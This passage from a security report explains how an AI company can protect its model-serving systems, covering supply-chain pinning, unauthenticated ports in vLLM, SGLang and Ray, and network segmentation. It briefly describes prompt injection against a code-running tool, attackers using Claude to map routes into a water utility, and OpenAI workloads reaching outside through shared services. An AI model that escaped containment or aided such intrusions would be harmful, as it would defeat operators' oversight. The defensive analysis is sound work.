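The shorter times suggest that researchers and registries are responding faster, though five cases are too few to establish a trend. Automated builds can still install a malicious version before it is removed. Suppose the example company rebuilds its serving container once a day at a random time and always takes the newest packages. A malicious version that is available for 152 minutes has an 11 per cent chance of getting in, and one available for 31 minutes has a 2 per cent chance. If the company rebuilds every two hours, the 152-minute version is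 certain to get in and the 31-minute version has a 26 per cent chance.

Developers can remove this element of chance by pinning, which means listing the exact version a project uses. The package manager then ignores newer versions until somebody changes the list. For a stricter check, the list can also include each file's hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file is altered even slightly. The package manager calculates the hash of each download and rejects any file whose hash does not match the one listed.

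An installer that checked for the real package's hash would have rejected the false torchtriton, even though its name was right. This check would not have protected someone who recorded the hash after downloading the false package, because a hash identifies a file without showing that it is safe. PyPI warns that the common command pip freeze records package names and versions but no hashes. A proper lock file lists the hash of every package, including indirect dependencies that developers might overlook.

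The list also has to cover the tools in the build pipeline. LiteLLM had pinned the package versions in its official image, but attackers still obtained its publishing credentials through a scanner in its pipeline. Model files can have recorded hashes too. Checking the example company's 1-terabyte model would take about 17 minutes at an assumed reading speed of 1 gigabyte per second, or less if the company splits the file and checks the parts in parallel.

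When a company pins software versions, somebody has to update them, and until then the company misses fixes for known security flaws. The company decides separately how long to wait before accepting a new version.

### An internal mirror

A mirror is a company's own server with copies of the packages its staff may use. Laptops and build machines download from it instead of from PyPI or npm. After the agent-framework attack, Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended a mirror of approved versions. He also advised deleting the build environment after every job and setting its credentials to expire within an hour, so that any malware that gets through has less to steal.

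Approving packages matters more than copying them to an internal mirror. Many mirrors automatically fetch and keep a package the first time someone requests it. Such a mirror would have copied the malicious version of LiteLLM just as it would a safe one, and could have kept supplying it after PyPI removed the original. For this reason, CISA told companies to search their internal package stores during the Shai-Hulud attack.

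The mirror also has to be the only source. If the package manager checks both the mirror and PyPI, an attacker may be able to get malicious code installed by registering one of the company's internal package names on PyPI. The torchtriton attack worked this way. PyTorch hosted the real package on its own index, but pip also checked PyPI and installed the malicious copy from there.

The example company could apply the same rule to all three kinds of download by adding a separate mirror for containers and models. Someone would then have to examine each new version and remove bad ones quickly. The mirror would also connect the internet to the protected network, and an intruder who could change the mirror's files could supply malware to every machine that relied on it.

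### What scanners can find

Package scanners look for known malicious code or suspicious behaviour. They help. Three security companies caught the agent-framework versions, and PyPI quarantined the first one within 31 minutes. But in the March LiteLLM attack, the first report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Anyone who installed the package before then had to rely on their own checks.

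Scanners that run a package to observe its behavior may miss code that runs only under certain conditions. The Ultralytics miner downloaded only on Mac and Linux, so a test on Windows would have missed it. The npm variant Microsoft described stopped on computers set to Russian. Packages that download their harmful code later are also hard to judge from their contents alone. A test machine should therefore resemble a real serving node but hold no real credentials.

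A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and search for functions that an attacker might use, such as those that run system commands. A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because Python installations contain thousands of functions and a seemingly harmless one may call a dangerous one. The scanner may also interpret an unusual file differently from the program that loads it. A list of permitted functions is safer, although it rejects some legitimate models. Refusing pickle files avoids the problem for the weights, but the company still has to examine any Python code that comes with them.

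Attackers can get in through a scanner itself, as they did with LiteLLM through Trivy. Scanners process untrusted files, and build pipelines often run them in the same environment as valuable credentials. A company can reduce this risk by running the scanner in a separate job that has no permission to publish or deploy.

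## Serving software that trusts its own network

An intruder on the office network may be able to run code on a serving node without using a malicious package. Much of the software that spreads a large model over several machines accepts messages from any computer that can connect to it, because its developers expected it to run on a private network. The example company doesn't meet that expectation, because its workstations and serving nodes share one network.

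### Why one model runs on several machines

The weights of a large model often do not fit in the memory of one machine's accelerators. Suppose each node in the example company has eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. One node holds 640 gigabytes, too little for the 1-terabyte model. Two nodes hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the weights and about 280 gigabytes of KV cache. The 40 nodes would therefore work as 20 pairs, and the nodes in each pair would have to exchange data for every token they produce.

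Engineers can divide the work in several ways and often combine them:

- **Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model. The accelerators then have to combine their partial results, typically twice per layer.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each machine a group of consecutive layers. Each machine passes its results to the next.
- **Expert parallelism** is for models made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process any one token. The machines hold different experts and send each token to the right ones.
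- **Data parallelism** runs several copies of the model, or of parts of it, on different requests. The copies exchange messages to coordinate their work.

Transferring KV cache between machines adds to this traffic. Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware that carries the traffic: NVLink can connect accelerators within a rack, while a network such as InfiniBand connects machines in different racks.

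These exchanges have to be fast. With tensor parallelism, a model with 80 layers needs about 160 exchanges per token, or 8,000 a second when generating 50 tokens a second. PyTorch supplies many of the functions for this traffic. According to the *Security* page of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, these functions include no authorisation "for performance reasons", send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. Performance is a stronger reason to omit encryption than to omit a check on who is connecting, because encryption adds work to every message, while two machines could do the check once at the start.

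The machines also exchange small control messages, such as instructions on which requests to process next. Developers have often encoded these with pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker who can send such a message to a serving node may be able to run code on it.

### Ports that ask for no credentials

A program listens for connections at a numbered address called a port. A server often has several network interfaces, for example one for the fast network between nodes and another for administration, and a program can listen on one or all of them. PyTorch's coordination service listens on all of them by default, even when the model runs on a single machine. The vLLM page describes this as known and intentional.

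In the example company, two of the five services on each node, cache exchange and work coordination, are of this internal kind, which makes 80 of the 200 services. If one of them runs code for anyone who connects, malware on any of the 500 workstations can use it without a password, session token or second factor. The malware does not have to reach an administrator's computer first.

Operators could follow the instructions and still leave a port open. vLLM had a setting that was supposed to restrict cache transfers to a private network address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, PyTorch listened on every interface whatever address the operator entered. OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* limits the problem to versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 with one particular cache-transfer method and vLLM's older engine, V0. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in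 a public catalogue.)

vLLM's connection to Mooncake, another system for moving cache between machines, had a similar fault. It listened on all interfaces and unpacked messages with pickle, and the advisory reproduced by Ecosyste.ms notes that operators could not restrict it to a private network. AVID's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* covers a related flaw, which vLLM's developers fixed in version 0.8.5.

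Some flaws let an outsider read messages without running any code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* explains that in one multi-node setup, anyone who could reach a vLLM port could listen to internal request traffic, possibly including users' prompts. Before the fix, operators could restrict the port to other vLLM machines. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) adds that vLLM chose the port number at random, which would have made it awkward to write a rule for that port alone.

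### ShadowMQ: one flaw in several frameworks

In 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its models, accepted network messages without authentication and unpacked them with pickle, using a convenience function from the Python version of ZeroMQ, a messaging library. They then found nearly identical code in other inference software. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* traces much of the repetition to developers who copied files from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another open-source inference engine, begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max Server.

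| Software | Response, as Oligo Security reports it |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format for plain data (October 2024) |
| vLLM | Made a new engine, V1, the safe default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
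| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Not fixed |

The developers chose two remedies. Meta and Modular changed the format so that a message can no longer name a function for the recipient to run, but a stranger who reaches the port might still send false data. NVIDIA added an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This keeps strangers out, but it would not stop an intruder who had already taken over a machine that holds the key. Using both remedies would protect better than either alone.

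Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but according to vLLM's own advisory, the developers "decided not to fix this issue" because the old engine, V0, had been off by default since version 0.8.0 and the repair would have required extensive changes. They advised anyone still using V0 across several machines to keep those machines on a secure network, as OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* records. V1 is unaffected. An operator who read only that the flaw was fixed might have kept using V0.

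An intruder who takes over the primary machine can also use this flaw to compromise the secondary machines, because they connect to the primary and unpack whatever it sends. AVID's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* calls the flaw an "escalation point". A barrier around the whole group would not prevent an intruder from spreading between machines inside it.

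Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. ZeroMQ has many uses outside AI, so the total does not show how many models are vulnerable. Oligo sells a product that detects such attacks, but the projects' own advisories support its central finding that several projects unpacked unauthenticated messages with pickle.

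### New SGLang flaws in 2026

In March 2026, after the 2025 disclosures, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that two parts of SGLang still unpacked unauthenticated messages with pickle. One handled multimodal generation, and the other let separate machines process inputs such as images before the main model used them. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, CERT/CC also reported that SGLang's scheduler for multimodal generation listened on all network interfaces by default.

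In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described a flaw affecting a backup system for models split by expert. CERT/CC had received no response from the maintainers, and no patch was available. The maintainers had begun replacing pickle with msgpack, but the setting that permitted pickle for internal messages was still on by default.

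Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws, again without patches:

- If the operator had set no API keys, an attacker could use two of SGLang's functions for distributing weights to copy the entire model.
- If the operator had set only the administrator's key, a status page could give out API keys.
- A filter that was supposed to block dangerous pickle functions had an incomplete list, the same weakness that limits scanners for model files.
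- The other three could let an attacker run code or read internal files.

These advisories all describe possible attacks, and none reports an actual one. Several of the flaws require an optional feature to be on. Even so, the March and July notes recommend restricting who can connect to the service, which in July was one of the few measures available to operators. SGLang's adopters include xAI, LinkedIn and Microsoft Azure, according to Oligo Security.

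### Flaws in NVIDIA's Triton server

Restricting internal ports does not help when the flaw is in the way a server handles ordinary requests. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server receives requests and routes them to the right model. In August 2025 NVIDIA published fixes for flaws in its Python backend, a component that runs models and other code written in Python. Three of them were dangerous in combination:

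- One allowed a request to write outside the memory intended for it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 8.1 out of 10.
- Another allowed a very large request to exceed a limit on shared memory and reveal information. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) gives it 7.5.
- The third allowed the server to read beyond the intended memory and leak what it found, as AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* records.

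The security company Wiz had reported the flaws to NVIDIA in May. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* describes how the three together could give an attacker control of the server. Wiz warned that attackers could steal models, read sensitive data, manipulate the model's answers and move deeper into the network.

Version 25.07 fixed all three. In September, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) disclosed another weakness involving the Python backend's shared memory, which could stop the service. The request port has to stay open to the gateway, so operators needed the updates even if they had isolated their internal ports well. A size limit at the gateway might have stopped the very large request, but on the example company's undivided network an intruder could bypass the gateway and connect directly to the node.

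### The dispute over Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. Developers can run programs on a Ray cluster through its dashboard or its job submission service. For years, neither required credentials. Bishop Fox, a security company that reported the missing check, warned that an attacker could gain access to every machine in a cluster. It advised users not to expose Ray's services to the internet or even to a local network.

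Anyscale, which develops Ray, disagreed in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, and that anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside the security boundary and has permission to run code, so a missing login gives them nothing new. In Anyscale's view, the boundary lies outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines from reaching the cluster. Anyscale had fixed the other four reported bugs, but it did not consider this one a vulnerability "or even a bug". It also feared that a login would give users a false sense of security, though it promised to add one as an extra precaution.

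Researchers answered with evidence of attacks. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* describes a campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 against organisations in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other fields. In November 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a new campaign by different attackers, who mined cryptocurrency on clusters and looked for cloud credentials. Once inside a cluster, they needed no further flaw to spread, because they could use Ray's own scheduler to start their programs on every machine.

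Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, though elsewhere in the same article they give the figure as more than 230,000. They had seen only a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the count is an upper limit on the vulnerable servers this scan could find. It also leaves out clusters that are reachable from office computers but not from the internet, which matter most for lateral movement. Nobody seems to have published a count of those clusters.

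Anyscale's technical point still holds, because a Ray cluster on a properly isolated network is safe from outsiders with or without a login. The attacks show that many operators did not isolate their clusters. Anyscale worried that users would rely too much on a login, but the users in these cases had neither a login nor isolation.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) marks the flaw as disputed in its entry *CVE-2023-48022*. Ray added authentication but left it off by default, and in November 2025 the security company VulnCheck registered that default as a new flaw. The CVE programme withdrew the new entry within a week, partly because the default was consistent with the vendor's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025).

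### What Ray has changed

Ray 2.52.0 introduced a token, a shared secret that every component and user of a cluster must present. It was disabled by default according to Ray's *Token Authentication*, so operators had to opt in, although *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) described it as opt-out. According to Ray's current guide, version 2.59 turns tokens on by default for local clusters, but an operator who starts one by hand without a token gets only a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters, including those that span several machines.

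The token would stop malware on a workstation that has never connected to the cluster. It would do less against malware on a Ray developer's laptop, because each person who connects needs a copy. By default, Ray stores the token unencrypted in the user's home directory, the kind of place the torchtriton malware searched. The token does not expire, and a cluster uses the same one for as long as it runs. Ray also sends it in readable form unless the operator encrypts the connection. If the ten administrators and, say, 40 developers in the example company had the token, malware on one random workstation would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If there were no token, the malware would be certain to have access.

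### What vLLM and Ray tell operators to isolate

vLLM and Ray both leave network security to the operator. vLLM's *Security* page calls all communication between nodes "insecure by default", and Ray's *Security* page states that operators must enforce isolation outside the cluster.

| | vLLM | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between machines | A dedicated, isolated network, with internal ports open only to trusted hosts | A controlled, isolated network for all components |
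| Access from outside | Only the port that takes requests, preferably behind a proxy | Dashboard, Jobs and Client services only for trusted people |
| Different workloads | Stricter isolation for tools that run code | Separate clusters, because Ray does not isolate jobs within one |
| Built-in credentials | The API key protects only some functions | Tokens add to network isolation and do not replace it |

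vLLM's API key protects only URL paths that begin with "/v1". An intruder who connects directly to the node could use other paths on the same port to generate answers or pause the service without a key, and would also bypass any safety filter that runs at the gateway. The vLLM page therefore recommends a reverse proxy, a program that receives every request first and forwards only those for approved paths. It also tells operators never to turn on development mode in production, because that mode lets a caller run arbitrary methods on the engine.

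Some platforms apply parts of this advice automatically. According to Ray's documentation, KubeRay, which manages Ray on Kubernetes, can generate and distribute the token. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of its OpenShift AI platform that isolates the network of every Ray cluster by default. Such defaults should help in companies where researchers start clusters without having read the security page.

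Attacks can still start inside a serving system that is isolated from the office network. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records that a malicious model could run code in vLLM versions before 0.22.0. Users can also ask vLLM to fetch an image from a web address, and unless the operator lists the permitted sites, that address may point to an internal service the user could not otherwise reach. One of vLLM's optional demonstration tools runs Python code written by the model, in a container that has no network isolation by default. A user who manipulates the model with a malicious prompt may therefore be able to attack PyTorch's unauthenticated ports from inside the protected network.

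## Dividing the network and limiting what may cross

vLLM and Ray depend on network isolation, and the usual way to provide it is segmentation, which means dividing a network into zones and allowing only listed connections between them. If malware on a workstation cannot connect to a serving node, it cannot directly exploit a flaw in the node's internal ports, even an unpatched one.

### From factory levels to rules for each program

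Factories and utilities faced this problem long before AI companies. They connect office computers to operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and furnaces. Many OT devices stay in service for decades and execute any command they receive, so the network has to block unauthorized access.

In the early 1990s, a group led by Theodore Williams at Purdue University drew up the Purdue model, which divides factory computing into numbered levels. It began as a way to organise a factory's work, and engineers later adopted it as a plan for dividing networks. In the version security engineers use today, level 0 is the physical process, level 1 holds sensors and controllers, level 2 holds the operators' control screens, level 3 holds the systems that manage the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 hold the business and office systems. Data normally passes only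 between neighbouring levels. Between levels 3 and 4 there is usually a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a small buffer network where connections from both sides end. An office program that needs production figures reads a copy in the DMZ instead of contacting the plant directly.

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial security, uses zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of communication channels between zones. The company assesses the risk to each zone, sets a target level of protection for it and specifies what each conduit may carry. This approach suits an AI company better than fixed levels because its systems don't form a clear hierarchy. For example, a build pipeline is neither above nor below the service that configures safety filters.

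Microsegmentation applies the same idea to individual workloads, meaning single programs or groups of programs that do one job. The rules can refer to a program's label or identity, so they still apply when the scheduler moves the program to another machine.

The example company's 40 serving nodes work in 20 pairs, and the coordination service on each node needs connections only from that node's partner. If any node may contact any other, there are 40 x 39 = 1,560 possible connections to these services. Rules that let each node contact only its partner's service reduce these to 40. An intruder who took over one node could then attack the coordination service on its partner, but not on the other 38. This requires a longer list of rules, and a mistake in one of them can stop the model from running.

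### One design for the example company

The design starts with a rule called default deny. A firewall compares the source, destination and port of each new connection with a list of permitted connections. It allows matching connections and their replies, blocks everything else, and can record the blocked attempts. A list of forbidden connections is less safe because the firewall would let through any harmful connection that somebody forgot to list.

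To draw up the list, engineers can record the network's traffic for a few weeks and ask each system's owner which connections it needs. Somebody has to approve every entry, because the recording may include connections that nobody needs or that an intruder made. It may also miss a job that runs only once a quarter.

**The gateway** is the only part of the serving system that ordinary workstations can reach. Guo and Tomlinson call the AI gateway a "critical security chokepoint" and recommend logging requests and the model's responses. They warn that weak authentication and poor configuration remain common in gateways. Any flaw in the gateway is exposed to all 500 workstations, so the company should patch the gateway first.

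Administrators connect to the nodes only through **two jump hosts**, so they aren't locked out if one fails. The company needs to require a second authentication factor and record administrators' actions only on these two machines. Neither measure stops malware that acts through a session an administrator has already opened.

**A separate management network** connects the baseboard management controllers, which can change a server's firmware. Ideally it has its own switches and cables, so that a configuration error on the main network cannot connect the two. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study of training clusters by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that an intruder in the management systems could spread across a whole cluster. It recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the class for systems that control everything else.

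**An outbound allow-list** limits the connections that the nodes can start. A serving node needs to reach its model storage, the container registry, its partner node and a few services for time and logs. None of these has to be on the internet. The list would make it harder for malware on a node to fetch more code or send stolen data out. It also has to cover DNS lookups, the route that the torchtriton malware used.

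New weights and software come in by a separate route. Guo and Tomlinson describe a data transfer node, a gateway for moving large files between external and internal storage, and call for monitoring and logging there.

With these rules in place, the main permitted connections are as follows.

| From | To | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 500 workstations | Gateway | 500 |
| 10 administrators' workstations | 2 jump hosts | 20 |
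| 2 jump hosts | Sign-in service on 40 nodes | 80 |
| Gateway | Request service on 40 nodes | 40 |

On the flat network, 500 workstations could each reach five services on each of 40 nodes, which makes 100,000 pairs of workstation and service. On the divided network, only 520 pairs cross from the office, and none of them ends at a serving node. An intruder on an ordinary workstation can contact one service instead of 200, and has to get through the gateway or a jump host before reaching a node.

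### Why 520 connections can be as dangerous as 100,000

The count weights all connections equally. One of the 20 pairs between administrators and jump hosts can lead to control of all 40 nodes, while most of the 500 pairs at the gateway only let an employee ask the model a question. The count also leaves out every service that both sides share.

Suppose the company keeps one login service, one package mirror and one backup system for everything, and all 500 workstations can connect to them. That adds 1,500 pairs, for a total of 2,020, which is still 98 per cent fewer than on the flat network. But each of the three can reconnect the zones:

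- An intruder who controls the login service may be able to create an administrator's account that the jump hosts accept.
- An intruder who can change files on the package mirror can put malicious code into the next serving container.
- A backup system can usually read files in every zone and write to them during a restore. An intruder there could copy the weights or replace current settings with altered ones.

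*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran on an American infrastructure operator. The testers took over a server running Ansible Tower, a program that configures many machines from one place. A key on that server let them into six sensitive business systems in six separate address ranges. The division between the ranges gave no protection because the server had permission to manage all of them.

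The defenders noticed that someone was using the key at unusual times. In a real attack, they would have had to shut down the server, causing downtime for hundreds of systems. A shared service can therefore spread an intrusion and make stopping it disruptive.

The safest remedy is to give the protected zones their own login, package mirror and backup services, although the company then has to pay for and maintain two sets of them. If the company shares a service, it can restrict who may change that service. A package mirror, for instance, could let workstations download files but accept new ones only from an approval process in the protected zone. The company should also treat any shared service as part of the most sensitive zone it serves, with the same patching, monitoring and login rules.

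### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI workloads that had no direct internet access reached outside systems through shared services. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI announced changes to the networks of its research clusters:

- **Approved destinations only.** OpenAI is restricting outbound connections to a tightly controlled list. It is also limiting detours through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links.
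- **Stricter rules for risky workloads.** High-risk or untrusted workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another system. They can use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and only where a specific task needs it. Other research workloads need case-by-case approval to use that service, including for live content.
- **Boundaries that workloads cannot change.** Gateways and independent firewalls enforce the restrictions. Further controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from altering its own limits or opening a new way out.
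- **Two layers of network isolation.** One set of controls works at the sandbox, the closed environment where a risky program runs, and another at the wider cluster. The sandboxes are virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer in software.
- **Fewer ways around.** OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach.
- **Monitoring of permitted connections.** Several independent controls look for attempts to get around the restrictions, for signs of intrusion or stolen data, and for unusual volumes of traffic.

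The design assumes that an intruder may already control a program, a service or a whole machine. OpenAI says it aims to leave few or no paths out of a cluster, even for someone who has taken over all of it. Two layers of defense help only if they can fail separately. If one administrator's account or configuration program can change both layers, an intruder who takes it over can remove them both.

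OpenAI describes several of the changes as still under way and gives no test results for the new network. The changes apply to research clusters and are mainly meant to keep activity inside them. A company worried about office malware has to keep it out of the serving system, but the services that both sides use would be the same weak point.

### What CISA's testers found on divided networks

CISA runs red-team exercises, in which its staff attack an organisation that has agreed to be tested. The published cases involve infrastructure operators and government bodies, but the testers often take a route similar to the one an AI company has to block.

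The infrastructure operator with the Ansible server is the most detailed case. The testers' deceptive emails failed, so they entered through a backdoor that somebody had left on a web server in the DMZ during an earlier security exercise. The DMZ was supposed to separate public servers from the internal network, but CISA found the two poorly divided. The testers took 61 private login keys and a password stored in plain text from a shared file system that held hundreds of users' home folders. After about two weeks they controlled a domain controller, a server that manages accounts and logins for the organisation's Windows computers.

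Most of the Linux machines could not connect directly to the internet. The testers got around this by using an internal proxy (a server that forwards other machines' connections) that was open to them. When they later tried to send out 1 gigabyte of mock data, a proxy probably blocked the first attempt, but they succeeded by sending the data in 100-megabyte blocks.

The organisation then gave the testers four address ranges to attack. They reached three but found no path to the fourth, which held the OT devices. This is the best evidence in the case that a division worked, though the testers may have missed a path. They also reached a database of readings from the devices, where they could have changed figures that the organisation used to make decisions. They opened the equipment's dashboard through an operator's workstation but had too little time left to explore it.

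The AI equivalent would be an intruder who cannot reach the serving nodes but can open the console that configures them or falsify the health reports administrators rely on. A list of blocked connections to the nodes would not show either possibility.

CISA tested two more organisations at the same time and published the results in August 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that the testers reached sensitive business systems and cloud resources at a government organisation without a response. The security tools had raised alerts, but thousands of false alarms hid them.

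At a water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Defenders isolated their workstations within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. CISA then asked the utility for access to one internal machine, to see what would have happened if nobody had noticed. From that machine, the testers took over the Windows domain and reached a jump host in the DMZ in front of the OT network.

Trout's *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes* summarizes CISA's advisory. A saved connection file on an office workstation showed who had access to OT. The jump host accepted a password from a file-transfer service and did not require a second factor. The testers could then see the OT network. They ran their own programs on the jump host, but the host blocked outbound internet connections, so the programs could not connect back to the testers. Running them also set off an alert, and defenders isolated the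 machine.

Testers logged in to the machine that was supposed to guard a water utility's control network, but the utility blocked their last step into the network itself. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water industry's security body, reports this as a blocked attempt to reach the control network.

Trout, which sells access-control products, argues that multi-factor login was the only measure at the utility that prevented anything, because the others took effect after a step in the attack had succeeded. But the same article also credits the outbound block with stopping the testers from getting further into OT. A second factor at the jump host might have prevented the login, and the outbound block limited what the testers could do after logging in.

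An earlier exercise also supports requiring a second authentication factor. CISA (2023) reports that in 2022, testers moved between the sites of a large infrastructure organisation and reached systems next to its sensitive ones. OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* notes that multi-factor authentication prompts kept them out of one sensitive system.

CISA and the US Coast Guard searched one organisation's network for intruders and found none. However, the risks they identified included insufficient separation between the office and OT networks, and administrator passwords shared across many workstations (CISA, 2025).

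WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes intruders who used Claude and GPT models against Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026, including a water utility in the Monterrey area. The intruders got into the utility's office systems, and Claude identified a gateway to the control systems as a promising target, but the attempt to enter failed. The article does not explain why, so the case does not show that segmentation worked.

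None of these cases measures how much segmentation helps. To do that, researchers would have to attack the same network twice, once flat and once divided, with equally skilled teams. The organisations CISA tested differed in their passwords, staff and monitoring as well as in their networks. The exercises show how boundaries fail in practice, but the example company can't use them to work out how far its risk will fall when it goes from 100,000 pairs to 520.

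### A guarded perimeter or zero trust

The design above relies heavily on a perimeter, a boundary around a trusted area. Its weakness is that anyone who crosses the perimeter with a stolen password may find services inside that require no further checks.

Zero trust removes the assumption that a machine or user is safe because of where it is on the network. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) set out the standard version in NIST's SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. A request for a protected service goes through these steps:

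1. A checkpoint in front of the service, called the policy enforcement point, intercepts the request.
2. The policy engine considers who is asking, the condition of their device, what they want to use and any signs of an attack.
3. If the engine approves, the policy administrator tells the checkpoint to open a connection for that session.
4. The checkpoint monitors the connection and can close it if the circumstances change.

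With these checks, the water utility's jump host could have refused a file-transfer account logging in from an unfamiliar machine. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the weaknesses in both 2026 exercises lay in configuration, credentials and permissions, and that CISA identified no previously unknown software flaw. Firewalls do little about such weaknesses when the intruder uses a permitted connection.

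Guo and Tomlinson also find traditional firewalls often inadequate against stolen credentials, insiders and supply chain attacks. They favour zero trust, but they go too far in claiming in their draft that it prevents an attacker from reaching or stealing the model even after one component is compromised. A compromised inference server already holds the weights in usable form, and an intruder who controls the policy engine can approve their own requests. A laptop infected during an employee's working day may also pass every check, because the employee and the device are both genuine.

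Zero trust also needs software that can check who is calling, which Ray clusters without tokens and PyTorch's internal ports cannot do. Operators can put a gateway that checks callers in front of some of these services, but others are too fast or too specialised for that, so a closed network is still their main protection. OT operators have the same problem with old equipment, and CISA (2026) and other US government departments have published a guide to adapting zero trust to it.

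According to SP 800-207, most organisations will probably combine perimeters and zero trust for some time. The example company would do this by checking identity on every connection to the gateway, the jump hosts and the control processes, and by keeping traffic between nodes on a closed network. An intruder would then need both a permitted route and an acceptable identity. How the company should protect its administrators' identities is a separate question that depends on how much power each account has.

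### Traffic that is too fast to inspect

Firewalls can examine the contents of connections as well as their addresses, but this takes time. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this method works poorly in AI training clusters because most of their traffic runs between machines inside the cluster, at volumes too high for ordinary inspection. It also says the networks that join the accelerators lack points where an operator could inspect traffic or enforce rules.

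AI networks also work differently from office networks. Guo and Tomlinson describe how AI networks use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory with little involvement from the operating system. The data may therefore bypass a firewall that runs in the operating system.

By a rough calculation, inspecting everything could slow the 80-layer model from the earlier example by about 14 per cent. The model makes 160 exchanges per token and produces 50 tokens a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. If all of these exchanges cross between nodes and inspection delays each by 20 microseconds, every token takes 3.2 milliseconds longer and the speed falls to about 43 tokens a second. The company would need roughly 16 per cent more hardware to serve the same number of users.

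Operators can control which machines belong to the fast network without inspecting what they send. InfiniBand, for example, lets an administrator divide a network into partitions, and machines in different partitions cannot exchange data. Some network cards can enforce rules outside the server's operating system. These rules confine an intruder to a small group of nodes, but they don't detect malicious messages between machines that are allowed to communicate.

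The think tank studied training clusters with a single owner and treats serving as a further complication. Serving is easier in one respect, because the traffic from the office is mostly text and administrators' commands. The example company can inspect this traffic thoroughly at the gateway and the jump hosts, and use partitions for the traffic between nodes.

### Testing that the rules still hold

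The separation between networks tends to weaken over time. An engineer opens a connection for an urgent repair and forgets to close it, or somebody installs a new server with an extra network cable. Comparing the firewall's settings with the approved list will find some of these changes. It will miss routes that bypass the firewall, so the company also has to try connecting from one network to the other.

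The example company could run these tests every night:

- From an ordinary workstation, try all 200 services on the nodes. Every attempt should fail.
- From each jump host, try all five services on every node. The 80 attempts to reach the sign-in service should succeed, and the other 320 should fail.
- From each node, try the coordination service on all the others. Only the 40 attempts between partners should succeed.
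- From a node, try an internet address and look up a name that is not on the allow-list. Both should fail.

Trying every service from all 500 workstations takes 100,000 attempts, or about 17 minutes at 100 attempts a second. Testing one workstation from each group that shares the same rules is faster, but could miss a single machine that somebody connected wrongly.

A test should also check whether anyone notices the attempt to cross. CISA's testers scanned several machines from a workstation they had taken over at the infrastructure operator, and the organisation did not report detecting the scan. CISA noted that those machines could not have communicated on a properly divided network. On a network with default deny, a workstation that tries to reach a node's internal port is either misconfigured or under someone else's control, so the alert deserves a prompt response.

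Scans find only direct connections. To look for indirect ones, testers can start with control of a shared service, such as the package mirror, and see what else they can reach. They can also search office workstations for saved connection files, as Trout recommends, since these often reveal routes missing from the network diagram. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly, and plans to move toward continuous automated attacks on them. It is also adding automated probes and decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them.

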